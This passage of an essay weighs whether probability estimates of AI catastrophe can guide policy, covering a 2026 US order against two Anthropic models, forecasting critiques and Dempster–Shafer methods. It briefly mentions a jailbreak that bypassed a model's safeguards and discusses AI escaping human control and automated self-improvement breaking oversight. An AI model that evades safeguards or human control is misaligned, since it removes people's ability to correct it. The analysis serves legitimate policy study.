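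A fixed limit on computing power also permits more risk each year, even if no official decides to accept more, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing power. A regulator that had stated the probability of catastrophe it was trying to stay below would at least have a reason to reconsider the limit, although that probability would be hard to defend, as is the choice of 10²⁴.

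### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The United States has already restricted access to advanced models without a new law. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary cybersecurity scheme, asking developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Former White House adviser David Sacks said officials would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

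Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026) describes the controls as the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

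The government's stated grounds did not include a probability of catastrophe. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he feared that foreign intelligence services might use the models and that someone might use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum, which cites Reuters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the vulnerabilities. Officials may have had classified estimates of the danger, but they published none.

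Anthropic's main objection was that the order would do little good. It said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists argued similarly in an open letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks" and that the order deprived defenders of useful tools.

In the first section's notation, the expected benefit of the order is r × p × L, where r is the share of the risk the order removes. If attackers can use another model instead, r is close to zero, and the order achieves almost nothing whether the probability of a serious attack is 1 percent or 50 percent. If Mythos 5 gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, r could be large. A test comparing the models' abilities could have helped settle this dispute, but a better estimate of p(doom) would not have.

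The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed its national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had accepted from the start that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. The episode somewhat supports that request, since outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would have been enough to impose or end the order.

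### Advisers' estimates before the bin Laden raid

Governments sometimes make major decisions after being given a range of probabilities. In 2011, American intelligence agencies suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Advisers reportedly gave Barack Obama estimates from 35 to 95 percent that bin Laden was there. Obama treated the odds as about even, ordered the raid, and later complained that such numbers were "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

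A break-even calculation shows when this range would have mattered. Suppose the raid would bring a benefit G if bin Laden was there and do harm H if he wasn't. It is worth ordering if

p × G > (1 − p) × H

so the break-even probability is H / (G + H). If the benefit was three times the harm, the raid was justified above 25 percent, and all of the estimates supported it. If the two were equal, the break-even point was 50 percent and the advisers' numbers pointed in different directions. Obama published no such calculation. His decision suggests that he thought the raid was worth the risk even at 50 percent, but no document shows that the width of the range affected what he did.

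Treating every estimate as a coin toss can waste information, though. If four advisers had said 35, 60, 80 and 95 percent, their arithmetic mean would be 67.5 percent and their geometric mean of odds would be about 74 percent. Both are well above 50 percent, so the choice of averaging method matters much less here than for estimates of AI extinction. The advisers were also judging whether bin Laden was in the house, an existing fact that better intelligence could have settled.

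Obama's complaint is an old one in intelligence work. Friedman and colleagues quote a leading textbook's question about how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction", and a 2007 statement by the National Intelligence Council that numbers would imply more rigour than its analysts intended. They found that coarse categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate, which suggests that the extra detail in percentages is real. They tried two, three and seven categories, to imitate phrases such as "we judge", "moderate confidence" and "very likely", and the result held for both short-term and long-term questions within the study. Many kinds of forecaster, including people without unusual numerical skill, gave percentages that contained useful detail.

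Verbal categories would lose even more information about AI catastrophe. If seven categories divide the scale from 0 to 100 percent equally, the lowest runs from 0 to about 14 percent. An analyst would have to use the same phrase for the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the tournament experts' 3 percent and the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. Even whole percentages would be too coarse, because 0.38 percent would round to zero. The minister with a policy that breaks even at 0.5 percent needs to know whether an estimate is above or below that figure, and the usual vocabulary of intelligence reports can't express the difference.

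*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with national security professionals. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those who read them as words. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. This suggests that a minister may benefit from receiving numbers even if some advisers are bad at producing them.

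Obama may also have been complaining that a single percentage doesn't show how confident an analyst is in the basis for it. Friedman and colleagues distinguish this confidence from the probability that a statement is true, and find that official documents often confuse the two. An adviser who says 60 percent after years of watching the compound gives the president the same number as one who says it after a short briefing. The president would learn more if each adviser also described the evidence behind the estimate and how much new evidence might change it.

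## The argument that the estimates are too unreliable for public policy

Describing the evidence behind an estimate more fully helps a president or a minister only if there is enough evidence to describe. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay that there is not enough for existential risk from AI. They object to using such forecasts in public policy, though not in research or privately within companies, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason. Nobody has to justify odds on a horse race, since people can decline the bet. But a government that stops companies from openly releasing AI models, which many people benefit from, has to explain the probability behind the restriction, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation.

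They largely accept that people can put a probability on a unique event, but object that these particular probabilities have too little to support them. The podcast Doom Debates missed this point when it accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024).

### Estimating without past cases or a theory

Most risk estimates start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might change its estimate by 20 percent. The choice is harder in geopolitics. In 2015 a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed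 many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that other serious risks also lack a clear reference class, and that forecasting them is still useful. Hickman works for the forecasting website Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute. Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, while newspapers and magazines were still publishing articles saying Russia would not invade. But this is a single success, chosen by an employee of the site, and forecasters had a precedent in Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea. Narayanan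 and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, so the example does little to show that it works for AI.

Even a long record of past events may not support an estimate for a far more severe one. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, which become rarer in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gave a 3 in a billion chance over 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude of deaths and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved downwards very slightly, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

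A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to infer how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI uses the number of calculations a brain performs to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Its assumptions are much shakier, and it doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

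Asteroid estimates are also easier to use because an analyst can calculate the risk if people do nothing, and then estimate how far a deflection programme would reduce it. AI has no natural "do nothing" case, since it exists only because people build it, and developers make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that. A forecaster can choose a baseline, such as existing laws and current safety spending, but few published estimates state one. Without a stated baseline, the minister doesn't know whether an estimate can serve as p in the break-even formula.

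Hickman responds to the lack of theory by pointing out that governments still have to divide resources among asteroids, climate change and AI. She argues that, for this purpose, a rich set of speculative scenarios about a larger risk may be more useful than a solid calculation for a very unlikely one. She is right that governments can't avoid the choice, because a government that spends nothing on AI safety because it can't estimate the risk has still ranked AI below everything it funds.

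Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can offer only subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses. They point out that the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament was 12 percent, while the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates was too close to zero to see on the published chart. They also read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI cooling the planet so that computers run faster. This criticism applies to both low and high estimates.

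### Why a track record reveals little about rare events

We often trust people who cannot explain their judgements if they have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't rely on track records in this way for existential risk, partly because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also use a thought experiment to argue that we can tell little from a forecaster's record about whether they overestimate the probability of rare events.

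Forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows the same probabilities but never reports less than 1 percent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take for the scores to show it?

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative. Someone who says 90 percent scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The same person's Brier score is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

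Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5 percent. F reports 0.5 percent and G reports 1 percent. F can expect to do better by about 0.0015 under the logarithmic score and 0.000025 under the Brier score. These are already tiny advantages, and F and G give different answers for only one event in 100. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage over all events is roughly

logarithmic score: ε² / 4 = 0.000025

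Brier score: ε³ / 3 = 0.00000033

F and G forecast different events in this experiment, so one of them may simply be luckier. A single score typically differs from the average by about 0.5 under the logarithmic rule and 0.2 under the Brier rule. Averaging N scores divides this noise by √N, so the number of forecasts needed depends on the square of the noise divided by the advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor drop the constants and keep only the powers of ε:

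logarithmic score: 1 / ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts

Brier score: 1 / ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts

With the constants included, F has a 95 percent chance of outscoring G after about 2 billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and 2 trillion under the Brier score. The Brier score requires far more forecasts because it squares an error that is already very small.

The experiment makes the problem look worse than it needs to be. People in a tournament usually forecast the same events, so luck affects both forecasters' scores and mostly cancels out. F would then need only about 100,000 forecasts under either score. F and G would agree on nearly all of those questions, so organisers who asked only about events with probabilities below 1 percent would need only a little over 1,000.

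Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, because that result would have only a 5 percent chance if they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". The same test would take about 30,000 events for forecasts of 1 in 10,000, though. The lack of comparable events is a more serious obstacle, because a good record on lightning deaths and bee stings might not carry over to AI.

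Reciprocal scoring pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers, so it avoids the wait until 2100, but it doesn't remove this obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's medians are now public, so participants in a future tournament could start from them and make small adjustments, which might narrow the range without anyone having learned anything about AI.

### Whether the estimates are too high

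Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors make the estimates too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe that AI could end the world. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Some forecasters are also effective altruists, many of whom already worry about AI. These biases are plausible, but the evidence from earlier sections is mixed. The 2023 survey's median was the same among researchers who had barely thought about the subject, but some very sceptical superforecasters declined to join the tournament.

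They also think that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so someone who is unsure has a reason to choose a number from the high end of their range. They specify in a footnote that the best report is the mean of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible, while the median may be closer to what we usually call a belief. If a forecaster finds 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent equally plausible, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is 2.2 percent. However, a minister calculating an expected loss needs the mean, so the higher number is not a distortion for that purpose.

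titotal describes a more worrying habit. Someone who knows little about volcanoes may feel that it would be arrogant to give the Yellowstone supervolcano less than a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so this show of humility produces a 700-fold error. People who know little about AI may choose 5 percent for the same reason.

But other habits push estimates down. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages, with a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. Trump won, and Silver had most likely underestimated how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next. Sceptics who list all the things that must go wrong before AI kills everyone could make the same mistake.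 titotal also mentions that people tend to assume the future will resemble the present.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive than those for overestimates. They leave out the reasons to expect underestimates mainly because advocates use high estimates, not low ones, to justify restrictions. Their argument about bias therefore depends partly on a view about who bears the burden of proof.

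### Who has to justify what

Readers of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can call it negligible. They also objected that nobody can be confident of the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. Hickman asks how large the increase would be. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that Lina Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. This implies a limit for optimism of around 0.015 percent, which is surprisingly definite given their distrust of such estimates.

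Narayanan and Kapoor answer that only those who want restrictions must defend their probabilities, because a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if people one day used those to argue for restrictive policies.

This position is consistent, and it answers the objection as far as bans are concerned, but it doesn't reduce the risk. A minister who rejects the policy with a break-even probability of 0.5 percent because nobody can prove that the risk is higher makes the same decision as one who believes it is lower.

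Governments also don't always place the burden of proof where Narayanan and Kapoor do. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, although this limits the company's freedom. One reason is that patients would bear the harm if the company was wrong. Similarly, everyone would bear the harm of an AI catastrophe, including people who never agreed to the risk. The unreliability of the estimates doesn't settle whether AI should be treated like a new medicine or like most other software. That is a political choice, and the essay's conclusion about restrictions depends on it.

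### What numbers add to a disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer experts to state their fears in words. They argue that experts now turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Hickman replies that words hide disagreements. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 percent. Both would become more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1 percent chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80 percent chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2 percent. By comparing these numbers, they learn that they disagree about the likelihood of an event they can watch for.

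The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's entire estimate of one in a million. Hickman calls the change tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is a thousandfold. The error rather supports her argument, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" and "more worried".

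Hickman also values numbers for accountability. She argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress should lose some credibility when they call the danger hype. This works for the forecasts of the cyberattack, which events will test, but not for the estimates of one in a million or 10 percent. Hickman herself says that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less to policymakers than identifying what might come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of what to forecast, favouring milestones such as AI's economic effects, provided that the definitions are clear.

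Ezra Karger defends the estimates by arguing that policy debates already contain unstated forecasts. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, he said that participants in congressional hearings assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. A published set of probabilities lets people say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and explain why. Karger compares this with surveys of professional forecasters, which have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly apt, because official statistics soon show whether an inflation forecast was right. A long series of AI forecasts would provide a useful record of how opinion changes, but it would not show whether the forecasts were becoming more accurate.

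Karger concedes that policymakers can hardly rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and that they will find analysts' accounts of how something might happen easier to use. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that forecasters should publish their methods and evidence, and they praise the tournament for doing so. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that only ask researchers for a number. That seems too strict, since such surveys are at least evidence that researchers take the risk seriously.

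### Policies that work at very different estimates

The alternative that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. If B is the value of a policy's other benefits, such as fewer ordinary cyberattacks, its break-even probability becomes

p* = (C − B) / (r × L)

When B is at least as large as C, the policy is worthwhile at any probability, and the minister can stop arguing about p.

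This test is demanding because it excludes cheap insurance against catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs 0.01 units more than its other benefits are worth and removes a fifth of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss. It breaks even if the probability of that loss is 0.005 percent, far below the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction. It still fails the test, because it would waste a small amount if the risk were negligible. A policy can also pass the test and be inadequate. Better cybersecurity might be worth its cost even if the risk were negligible, but do very little against an AI system that had escaped human control.

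Another way to cope with disagreement is to make burdensome measures conditional. Under "if-then commitments", developers act only when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. Open Philanthropy describes these commitments as compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects no dangerous abilities for decades can accept one because it should impose little burden until then. However, the commitments depend on accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy warns that tests are not on track to fill this role.

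In November 2025, two groups with very different expectations about AI looked for policies they could both support. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change society more gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. The two groups wrote about the policies they could both support in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini.

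| Subject | What both groups support | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Investing in it, but not relying on it as the only defence | Whether other controls would be enough for AI that outperforms top humans |
| Critical systems | No autonomous control by current AI of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions | The *AI 2027* group might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
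| Transparency | Required disclosure of safety measures, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Nothing stated |
| Government expertise | Building the capacity to follow AI development and evaluate models | Nothing stated |
| Use of AI in the economy | Generally good, and helpful for defence against AI-enabled attacks | Nothing stated |
| Secret, rapid AI progress | Governments should watch for it, and companies should share information about capabilities and safety incidents | Whether automated AI research would cause rapid progress at all |

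Neither group gives a probability of catastrophe, and they didn't need one to draw up this list. But the list omits the most expensive proposals, such as a pause, licences or limits on computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor told governments in 2024 to reject restrictions on AI development, whereas Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, also rejects the idea that governments can give "speculative" risks a lower priority.

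The groups also agreed on the direction of policy but not on its scale. "Investing in alignment research" could mean $100 million or $100 billion, and someone who thinks catastrophe is likely should want to spend much more than someone who thinks it is remote. Even if the minister adopted every measure in the table, she or he would still need some view of the probability to set the budget.

### Changes of view in 2026

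Both sides have since moved a little, though neither has abandoned its position. By the time of the joint statement, the *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed back their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, to 2030, 2033 and 2035. They later moved their forecasts earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly again and put progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do if nothing slows its development, and they do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

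Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously without "losing sleep over it". In a September post, he went further and wrote that fully automated self-improvement is where human control over AI could break down. He called it a more important and more tractable target for regulation than computing power or thresholds of harm.

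This seems to be the closest that either Narayanan or Kapoor has come to revising their 2024 argument, since a rule against such automation would restrict AI development. Narayanan didn't propose a specific law or give a probability. He argued that people need enough points in the process to check what AI is doing. Critics can examine that explanation in a way they can't examine a bare percentage, so it is closer to the kind of justification he and Kapoor had demanded from others.

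In their joint statement, the two groups also promised measurements that would show whose predictions are coming true. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed how to evaluate advanced AI. Narayanan is a co-author, but no one who wrote *AI 2027* took part. A shared measure would be valuable because both sides would have accepted it before knowing the result.

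Kokotajlo also found some agreement with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, when they debated in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Erdil gave around 20 percent. They agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause AI development. They also disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people if the systems vastly outnumbered and outthought them, so they might have disagreed about a pause even if they had shared a forecast of the explosion.

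## A proposal to report belief and plausibility instead of one probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to state their fears in words, while Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants them to give more numbers. In a brief the Center published in May 2026, Lohn agrees that there is little evidence about existential risk from AI and argues that a single probability hides how little there is. An expert who says 1 percent may have strong reasons to expect safety, or may know almost nothing and choose a low number by default. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

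### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Lohn's measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, building on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster. In this theory, Belief is the weight of the evidence for an event, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against it.

The die from the first section has one visible side with a star, two visible blank sides and three unseen sides. One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly don't, so the Plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. The gap comes entirely from the unseen sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

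An analyst can write the same information as a triplet, [evidence for, evidence against, ignorance], whose parts add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. If C is the evidence for catastrophe, N the evidence against it and I the ignorance, then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Ordinary probability has no equivalent of the third number. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives an engineering example of the problem this can cause. One of three components has made a system fail. A specialist in the first component thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it was responsible, and knows nothing about the other two. Splitting the remaining 70 percent equally between those two would be as unjustified as choosing 1/3 for the blue marbles in the first section's urn. Under Dempster–Shafer theory, the analyst can assign the 70 percent to the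 pair without dividing it.

The theory works best when people can judge a source separately from what the source says. In Lohn's courtroom example, Mrs. Peacock is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is reliable, he did it, but if she isn't, her testimony is not evidence either way. The triplet for his guilt is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2], and her 20 percent unreliability does not count as evidence of his innocence.

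A weight of 0.8 is harder to interpret than a betting price. Denœux (2020) describes a standard approach of comparing the evidence to a randomly coded message. Evidence with a weight of 0.8 is like a message that would mean "Mustard is guilty" under 80 percent of the codes its sender might have used, and nothing useful under the rest. Few AI experts have practised thinking about evidence in this way.

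### How groups 250-fold apart could share a Belief

Lohn applies triplets to the sceptics and concerned participants of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose initial medians were 0.1 and 25 percent. He converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives 1/3, as before. It also allows both groups to have the same Belief in catastrophe.

| | Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
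|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1 percent | 0.0005 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25 percent | 0.0005 | 0.9985 |

If these triplets were right, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much remains unknown. The sceptics would consider the case against it substantial, while the concerned group would consider it almost non-existent.

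Lohn made up the triplets to show what is mathematically possible, and nobody asked the participants for theirs. He expects that the real groups had different Beliefs because they made different assumptions about how the world changes.

The arithmetic is another reason to doubt that the groups shared a Belief. Under Lohn's formula, Belief cannot exceed the probability, so any Belief the sceptics held was at most 0.001. The concerned group could share that Belief and still arrive at 25 percent only if they were at least 99.6 percent ignorant, with a triplet such as [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Most of them were AI safety researchers, and it would be odd for them to claim to know almost nothing about their own subject. Their estimate would also be extremely sensitive to small changes in evidence, since raising the evidence for catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.003 would double it to 50 percent.

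Lohn is more convincing when he points out that an expert could mean many things by 25 percent. An expert who thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0]. An expert who has some evidence of danger, no evidence of safety and a great deal left to learn could mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], using "probability" to mean Belief. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second, but a minister who hears only "25 percent" can't tell which one the expert means.

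### Combining two experts

Lohn next imagines two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen. To combine their views, an analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean.

Suppose the remainder is ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The weight on neither expert's evidence establishing catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's own figure. Neither expert offered evidence against catastrophe, so its Plausibility is 1.

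If the remainder is counter-evidence, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives a weight of 0.03 to both experts' evidence pointing to catastrophe and 0.68 to both pointing to safety. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence points to catastrophe and the other's to safety (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2).

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Belief becomes 0.03 / (1 − 0.29), or 0.042, and since there is no ignorance, Plausibility is also 0.042. Ron Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance. This gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Sentz and Ferson say one can consider this treatment "epistemologically honest" because it doesn't alter the evidence to remove the conflict.

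Discarding conflict can be reasonable, though, because a contradiction can be evidence about the witnesses' reliability. Suppose Mrs. Peacock blames Colonel Mustard for the murder, but Miss Scarlett, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If only one person did it, the witnesses can't both be reliable, so the court can rule out that combination, which had a weight of 0.6. The case where only Mrs. Peacock is reliable had a weight of 0.2, and dividing that by the remaining 0.4 gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt.

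Lohn also considers an analyst who treats the remainder as counter-evidence but trusts each expert only 30 percent. This analyst multiplies the first two numbers in each triplet by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. If the experts have read the same articles but interpret them differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to sum to 1.

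| How the analyst treats the two statements | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is counter-evidence | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is counter-evidence | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Counter-evidence, 30 percent trust | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Counter-evidence, 30 percent trust | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Counter-evidence, 30 percent trust | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

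Every row uses the same expert judgments, so the analyst's choices alone change Belief from 0.03 to 0.32 and Plausibility from 0.042 to 1. Confusingly, 0.32 appears as both a lower bound and an upper bound.

The differences grow with the number of experts. Suppose ten experts all say 20 percent. If the remaining 80 percent is ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.89. If it is evidence against, Dempster's rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at about one in a million, while Yager's rule gives a Belief of nearly zero and a Plausibility of 0.89. These are strange summaries of ten people who agree, and logarithmic pooling would leave their estimate at 20 percent.

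Dempster's and Yager's rules produce such extreme results because they treat each expert as an independent source of evidence. Lohn says the rules are meant for independent assessments. But AI experts mostly rely on the same experiments and arguments, and the tournament's participants had even seen the same list of earlier estimates. Logarithmic pooling therefore usually seems the better choice. When nobody reports ignorance, it is the same as the geometric mean of odds, which Bates used without needing Belief or Plausibility.

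Dempster's rule also implicitly assumes that both experts started at 50 percent. Its 4.2 percent is what Bayes' rule would give if they had started there and then found independent evidence that lowered their estimates to 15 and 20 percent. If they had started at 1 percent, the evidence must have raised their estimates to 15 and 20 percent, and combining it would give 81 percent. An analyst who doesn't know the starting point can't tell whether the two estimates together are reassuring or alarming.

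### When Plausibility excludes nothing

A Plausibility of 1 means only that nobody has offered evidence against an event. A danger that nobody has studied has the triplet [0, 0, 1], so its Plausibility is 1. Plausibility also rises when an analyst trusts an expert less. An expert whose triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.2. If an analyst trusts this expert only 30 percent, the triplet becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] and the Plausibility rises to 0.76.

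Lohn writes that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so motivate more aggressive policy. Those numbers would be a poor reason for such policy, because the same ignorance also makes safety plausible. In the hypothetical triplet for the concerned group, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.9985 and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 0.9995. Advocates on either side could quote the number that supported their position, and someone who considered both would still need a rule for choosing a policy from such wide bounds.

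The formula for converting triplets into probabilities can also turn weak evidence into certainty. For the second expert's triplet of [0.2, 0, 0.8], it gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0), or 100 percent, even though the expert has modest evidence of danger and admits to being 80 percent ignorant. It would give the same result if the evidence had a weight of 0.0001, and for complete ignorance it requires dividing zero by zero. Lohn doesn't convert the second expert's triplet himself, but he suggests [0.25, 0, 0.75] as one meaning of the concerned group's 25 percent, and the formula converts that to 100 percent too.

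Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance effectively means starting from 50 percent. But weak evidence shouldn't move anyone from 50 to 100 percent. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, offers a more sensible translation. When someone says they think a claim is true but are only 20 percent sure, they usually expect the listener to become more confident in it. Pearl treats evidence that supports a claim to degree s as multiplying the odds by 1 / (1 − s), which is 1.25 when s is 20 percent. This would move a listener from 50 to 56 percent, from 25 to 29 percent, or from 0.1 to 0.125 percent. The effect depends on the listener's starting point, which isn't part of the triplet.

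### Zadeh's and Pearl's objections

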